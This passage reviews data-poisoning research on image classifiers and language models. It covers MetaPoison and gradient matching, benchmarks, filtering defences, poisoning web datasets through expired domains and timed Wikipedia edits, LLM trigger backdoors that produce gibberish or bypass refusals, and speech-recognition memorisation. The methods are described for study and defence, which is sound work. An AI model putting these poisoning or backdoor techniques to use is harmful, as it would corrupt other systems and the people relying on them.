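The test closest to real use was on Google Cloud AutoML Vision, a commercial service that trained an image classifier on a customer's pictures without revealing the network's design or training settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dog images made using ResNet-20, and trained two models for each of ten target bird images. With 250 poisoned images, or 0.5 percent of the training set, more than 15 percent of the attacks succeeded, and accuracy on other images hardly changed.

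Fifteen percent of 20 models is only three, so the result is a rough estimate. It shows that poisons made on one network can work on a commercial system whose design the attacker doesn't know. But Huang and colleagues supplied all the training data themselves, so the test provides little evidence of how the attack would work for someone who can add images to a dataset but can't see the rest of it.

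MetaPoison works from a stated goal, not a fixed recipe such as feature collision, so the attacker can change the goal. In a self-concealment attack, the poisons come from the target's own class and make the model assign the target to a different one. Huang and colleagues give the example of someone who submits altered reference photographs so that a face-recognition system later fails to recognise that person. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in all 20 trials with birds and 19 of 20 with airplanes. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than a particular wrong label.

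The poison budget was also 10 percent. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so the attacker altered every bird image or every airplane image in the training set. That would be unrealistic for pictures collected from the web, but less so for face recognition, where a person may supply all of their own reference photographs.

In another variant, the attacker used poisons from all ten classes, altering 1 percent of the training set in each, to make the model give a bird any label the attacker chose. This worked in about half of the trials. Feature collision can't do this, because it can only give the target the label of the poisons that surround it.

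### Was it practical?

The paper's title describes MetaPoison as "practical". The NeurIPS reviewers agreed that the method was important, according to the meta-review, but their scores were borderline and the conference asked for extra emergency reviews. Several reviewers thought the individual techniques were not new, and much of the disagreement was about how closely the experiments matched a real attack.

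One reviewer objected that the attacker knows the entire training set, and asked how the attack would perform with only partial knowledge. The final paper comes closest to answering this with a test in which only some of the poisons reach the victim. Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisons together and gave the victims 500 of them. These worked better than 500 poisons made as a complete set. They found this counter-intuitive and tentatively suggested that the larger set gave the optimiser more freedom.

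This is useful to an attacker who posts pictures online and can't control which ones the victim collects. However, it doesn't answer the reviewer's question, because the surrogates had trained on the same clean images as the victim. An attacker with similar but different data might do much worse, as the polytope attack did when the two training sets did not overlap.

The same reviewer pointed out that the target is one fixed image, chosen before training. This is a serious limitation for face recognition, where the camera takes a new picture each time and the attacker can't know its exact pixels in advance. Huang and colleagues had tried several targets at once in the ICLR version, but with the same poison budget the attack became less reliable because the targets differed too much from one another. They also didn't show that poisons made for one photograph of a face would work on a new photograph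 of the same person, which the self-concealment example would require.

Another reviewer questioned how much harm a single misclassified image could do. Huang and colleagues replied that targeted attacks are the more worrying kind in practice. The reviewer disagreed, citing a 2016 attack that had no single target but compromised the normal operation of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. The harm surely depends on the system, since one wrong label matters much more in a malware filter than in a photo album.

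The reviewer also objected to the success rate, suggesting that if an attack on Google's service works about a fifth of the time, a victim could train several models and take a majority vote. Whether this would work depends on how the successes are spread across birds. If every bird has a 20 percent chance of being misclassified each time a model trains, a vote of five independent models cuts the attacker's success rate to about 6 percent. But if one bird in five is misclassified 90 percent of the time and the others almost never, the average is still close to 20 percent and a vote hardly helps, because most of the models agree on the wrong label for the vulnerable bird.

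Huang and colleagues found that the second case is at least partly true. When they used poisoned frogs against 20 airplanes, success varied widely from one airplane to the next. They had only two Google models per bird, too few to settle the question for that service. Voting would probably protect only some targets, and an attacker free to choose the target could use surrogates to look for a vulnerable one.

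The weakest claim was Huang and colleagues' suggestion that MetaPoison may make neighbour-based filters such as Deep k-NN less effective, because its poisons do not lie among the target's class. The evidence was a plot of one fine-tuning attack with five poisons, and a reviewer pointed out that they had not run the filter. Their own results also give reason to doubt the claim, since in the network trained from scratch the poisons did lie near the target's class in the early layers. They suggest that a future defence might exploit this.

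### What the authors advised

In a closing statement on broader implications, Huang and colleagues put data governance first. They recommend that no single source supply a large share of the training set, or even of one class. This would block the self-concealment attack in the form they tested, which needed a whole class. It would be less effective against an attacker who posts pictures under many names.

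They also suggest running a new model alongside the old one for a while and comparing the two models' answers before relying on the new one. This catches the attack only if the target appears during the trial, and an attacker who knows about the trial could wait until it ends.

Huang and his colleagues consider it unlikely that defences against targeted poisoning "will ever be fully sufficient", because the victim doesn't know which input to check. They advise against relying on a model's output alone for decisions that affect security, and suggest adding other checks, such as tools that help people see why a model gave its answer.

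Three of the MetaPoison authors, not including Huang, soon helped to develop a fairly effective defence. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the defender attack the model during training. The program splits each batch, turns most of the images into poisons aimed at the rest, and trains the model to label every image correctly. Over 20 trials of training from scratch, this cut MetaPoison's success rate from 69.5 to 10 percent.

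When Geiping and colleagues used this defense in last-layer transfer, accuracy fell from 92.0 to 88.6 percent and training took about five times as long. The defender must also decide in advance how large a change to each pixel to guard against.

Huang and colleagues were more cautious about the threat than their title suggests. Making poisons took far more computing power than altering an input to a finished model, and they expected the amount needed to grow at least in proportion to the size of the dataset. They wrote that MetaPoison was "unlikely to be the dominant threat to real-world systems" unless an attacker had no other way to reach the goal. They added that later research might reduce the computing power required.

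They also proposed a benign use. A photographer could publish slightly altered pictures that would make any model trained on them mislabel one secret image. The photographer could then test a company's model on that image to check whether the company had used the pictures without permission. The fixed target isn't a problem here, because the photographer keeps the image and chooses when to test it. The poison budget is a bigger obstacle, because one person's pictures would rarely make up 1 percent of a large training set.

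## 2020 to 2026: larger attacks, common benchmarks and language models

The computing time needed to attack networks trained from scratch fell sharply within five months of MetaPoison. Jonas Geiping and Liam Fowl, who had both worked on MetaPoison, were joint first authors of *Witches' Brew* in September 2020, and Huang was the third of its seven authors. Their attack could make poisons for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in less than four hours of graphics-processor time. They estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days.

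### Matching gradients

Training on the target with the wrong label *a* would push the weights towards classifying it as *a*. An attacker who must keep the labels correct can use other images to push the weights in a similar way.

Write *g*ₜ for the gradient of the loss on the target with the label *a*, and *g*ₚ for the summed gradient of the losses on the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker computes both on one trained surrogate and changes the pixels of the poisons to minimise

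$$B = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so *B* is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Their lengths cancel out, which helps because gradients are much larger at some stages of training than at others.

Suppose a network has only two weights, with *g*ₜ = (3, 4) and *g*ₚ = (4, 3). The cosine is 24/25, so *B* is 0.04. A training step on the poisons with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.04, −0.03). To a first approximation, the loss on the mislabelled target changes by 3 × (−0.04) + 4 × (−0.03) = −0.24, so training on correctly labelled images has moved the network towards the wrong label for the target.

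Geiping, Fowl and their co-authors proved that ordinary training will keep lowering the attacker's loss if its steps are small enough and the angle between its gradient and *g*ₜ stays below 90 degrees by some fixed margin. They acknowledged that the second condition is strong. The attacker aligns the gradients at a single setting of the weights, and the victim passes through many others. In their CIFAR-10 measurements, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative after the first phase of training on clean data.

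MetaPoison requires a lot of computation because it uses 24 surrogate networks. *Witches' Brew* estimates the total at nearly 8,900 passes through the training set. Its own method, gradient matching, needs only one trained network, which the attacker can often download, and computes gradients only for the target and the poisons. The attacker therefore doesn't need a copy of the victim's other training images, a requirement that a MetaPoison reviewer had considered unrealistic. In the experiments, however, the surrogate had been trained on the clean version of the victim's dataset.

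Data augmentation cut the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 32.5 percent. The team raised success back to 91 percent by applying similar random changes while making the poisons.

With 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching succeeded in 90 percent of trials on ResNet-18, compared with 42.5 percent for MetaPoison. The comparison may be slightly unfair to MetaPoison, which Huang and colleagues had tuned for smaller pixel changes combined with a colour shift.

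On ImageNet, the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials, each with a different target and its own ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Only 0.05 percent of the images were poisoned, and no pixel changed by more than 8 levels. However, all the poisons came from one of the 1,000 classes, which makes up only about 0.1 percent of ImageNet. The attacker therefore altered about half the pictures in that class, and nearly all of them in tests that poisoned 0.1 percent of the images. Limiting how much of a class any single source can supply, as the MetaPoison paper recommends, would block the attack in this form.

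The team also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's AutoML service, this time letting each pixel change by up to 32 levels. They trained five models with the same target. The attacker's label was the top prediction of one model and among the top five predictions of all five.

### The same conditions for every attack

These attacks were hard to compare because each paper had used its own networks, image limits and training settings. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested several of them under common conditions. Tom Goldstein was the last author of this paper too, so the group that had developed the attacks also helped test them.

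They first re-created the original tests, using full fine-tuning for feature collision and last-layer transfer for the polytope attack Huang helped develop. They then changed one condition at a time. Most of the success rates come from 100 trials with randomly chosen targets and base images.

| Condition | Feature collision | Polytope attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, re-created | 92% | 88% |
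| Victim pretrained with a standard optimiser and data augmentation | 51% | under 20% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Pixel changes capped at 8 levels | 7% | 80% |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

Feature collision depended heavily on an outdated network and on visible changes to the images. In one example, the attack made a cat unrecognisable. The last row supports the MetaPoison reviewer's objection that the target is one fixed image. If flipping a photograph defeats most attacks, a new photograph of the same object probably would too.

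For the benchmark itself, Schwarzschild and colleagues let every attack change each pixel by at most 8 levels. In the last-layer transfer test, the victim network was pretrained on other data and then trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. Feature collision succeeded in 22 percent of trials when the attacker knew the network and 7 percent when the attacker didn't. (The paper's appendix gives lower figures, 16 and 3.5 percent.) Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85 percent of trials against a known network but 8.5 percent against unknown ones.

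When networks were trained from scratch on data containing 500 poisons, feature collision succeeded in about 1 percent of trials. Gradient matching averaged 26 percent across three network designs. Its success ranged from 45 percent on ResNet-18, the design used to make the poisons, to 8 percent on VGG11. The *Witches' Brew* team later made poisons using two surrogates of each design, which raised success on VGG11 to 35 percent.

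Schwarzschild and colleagues cite MetaPoison but did not test it, so their benchmark is not evidence for or against its results. The later figures for its success on CIFAR-10 come from *Witches' Brew* and the defence paper by Geiping and colleagues, and both teams included MetaPoison authors.

The benchmark also cast doubt on the usual practice of stating a poison budget as a percentage of the training data, which alone indicates little about how hard an attack is. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisons at 1 percent of the data while enlarging the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. The polytope attack's success rate fell from 100 to 26 percent, but feature collision's rose from 46 to 78 percent.

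To see how many images one source might supply, they also checked which websites the first 100 Google Images results came from for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the 100. An attacker who controlled a tenth of one ImageNet class would control 0.01 percent of the whole dataset, which is a fifth of the smaller budget in the ImageNet tests described above.

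### Defences against gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues trained their defended models against gradient matching, and the defence worked best against this attack. In training from scratch, it cut the attack's success rate from 90 percent to zero, even though the attacker knew about the defence and had trained the surrogate in the same way. The result comes from 20 trials, so the true success rate could be as high as about 15 percent.

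Han and colleagues went back to filtering in 2026. Their filter, SAGE, starts from 22 training images that an expert has already checked: two clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset measures the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between each remaining image *i* and each checked image *j*. SAGE then estimates the probability that image *i* is a poison as

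$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where *g*ⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and a larger *τ* gives more weight to the most similar images. It discards every image that scores at least 0.5. Fitting a classifier to only 22 images would almost certainly overfit, whereas this formula has nothing to fit to them.

Gradient matching succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of trials without a defence, depending on the limit on pixel changes, and in 0 to 5 percent after SAGE filtering. The filter removed at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, along with about 330 to 420 clean images.

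The results for Deep k-NN, which Han and colleagues tested for comparison, make these figures harder to interpret. Deep k-NN caught only 19 to 56 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success dropped to 5 to 10 percent. Accuracy also fell by about five points, although the filter discarded less than half a percent of the training images, which should hardly affect accuracy. A difference in how the researchers trained the defended and undefended models could explain both drops. If so, SAGE's figures overstate its effect too.

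SAGE also needs two confirmed poisons to start. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional inspectors missed over 86 percent of such poisons, and suggest that forensic work after an incident could uncover some. But a targeted attack may cause no incident until the target appears, and even then it produces only one wrong answer.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from March 2026, concludes that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks. This seems too pessimistic for small image datasets, and the supporting work it cites dates from 2021 and 2022. There is much less evidence against the survey's conclusion for larger datasets. The largest training set in Han and colleagues' tests had 100,000 images, and SAGE caught only about half of the poisons in it.

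### Getting poisons into web data

Huang's papers assume that an attacker can post pictures online and wait for a victim to collect them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could ensure that the victim would collect the pictures.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million pictures, which users have to download themselves, often long after the list came out. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures from the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues found that 60 dollars a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought some domains themselves, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in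 six months that they could have poisoned.

To test whether this was enough to affect a model, they replaced 1,000 pictures in a local copy of LAION-400M (0.00025 percent of the dataset), left the captions unchanged and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60 percent of cases. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

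An attacker who owns a domain can't change the captions, just as Huang's attacker can't change the labels, but can serve any picture, including one that the caption doesn't describe. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on uncurated data don't need to get past human annotators. Collecting data from the web therefore makes poisoning easier, but it also removes much of the reason to keep the poison clean-label, unless the victim filters out pictures that don't match their captions.

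Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs of such an attack and found none. They recommended that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does, so that users can detect replacements. Six of the ten datasets they examined adopted such checks. But harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also alter the code.

Their other attack targets text. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which many developers use as training data. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page minutes before the program copies it. Even if an editor soon reverses the change, the snapshot keeps it.

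### Backdoors in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as language models get larger. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and Carlini was a senior adviser.

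They planted backdoors, which differ from Huang's attacks because they need a trigger in the prompt. The poisoned documents also contained gibberish, so they would not have passed as ordinary text. The paper does not cite Poison Frogs, MetaPoison or *Witches' Brew*.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

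The attack worked on every model with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. It can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean text for the two smallest models also made little difference.

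The pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The results were similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that normally follows. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. More complex behaviours might need more poisoned examples.

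The near-constant number of poisons probably does not carry over to attacks like Huang's. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to change the model's response to the trigger. Huang's attacks have no trigger, and if the target is a photograph of a bird, every additional clean picture of a similar bird is evidence for the correct label. None of the studies described here tested a triggerless attack with a fixed number of poisons across datasets as large as those of Souly and colleagues.

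Souly and colleagues mention work that is closer to Huang's in one respect. Bouaziz and co-workers (2025) used gradient-based optimisation to make a language model learn a response to a particular prompt without including that prompt in the training text, so a defender can't find the attack by searching the data for the prompt.

### What speech recognisers memorise

At Google, Huang studied what a model can reveal about its training data. Speech recognisers often work with a separate language model, which helps to choose between words that sound alike. This language model may have trained on transcripts that contain private information. Huang, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Unintended Memorization in Language-Model-Fused ASR*, asked whether someone who can only submit audio and read the resulting transcript could detect what the language model had memorised. (ASR stands for automatic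 speech recognition.)

They added canaries, which are random strings of letters such as "o e g d b u", to a training set of about 300 million utterances. Some appeared once and others up to 32 times. As a control, they trained another language model on different random strings, so it learned the format but not the particular letters. They then used a speech synthesiser to read the canaries aloud to the recogniser and counted the errors in its transcripts.

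For canaries that appeared only once, the error rate was 21.2 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for the control. The difference grew when a canary appeared more often or the language model was larger.

Huang and colleagues also tried to identify individual training examples. They left the first part of a spoken string clear and added noise to the rest, so that the recogniser had to rely more on its language model. If the transcript was exactly right, they guessed that the string had been in the training set. These guesses were correct 58 percent of the time for strings that had appeared once, only slightly better than chance, and about 80 percent of the time for strings that had appeared eight times. The test found about half of the strings that had appeared eight times.

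To reduce memorisation, the researchers used per-example gradient clipping, which limits how far any one training example can change the weights. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length before averaging the batch. With the strictest limit, the error rate on canaries that had appeared once was 3.6 percent below the control's, compared with 15.5 percent below without clipping. Accuracy on ordinary voice searches hardly changed. Clipping did little to reduce memorisation of canaries that had appeared 16 or 32 times.

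*Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) cites this work and extends the question to large speech recognisers themselves. Clipping effectively eliminated the memorisation the researchers measured in those models.

Unlike poisoning, memorisation needs no attacker during training. Huang and colleagues planted the canaries only to measure leakage. The people at risk are those whose words are in the data. In both cases, though, a few examples in a very large training set can have a lasting effect on the model.

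A remedy for privacy leaks may not work against poisoning. Differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any single example, combines clipping with random noise. Huang and colleagues used only the clipping, because noise tends to make large models much less accurate. But Geiping and colleagues cite earlier research that found noise to be the main protection against poisoning. In the *Witches' Brew* experiments, adding enough noise to bring the attack's success rate below 15 percent reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even on CIFAR-10.
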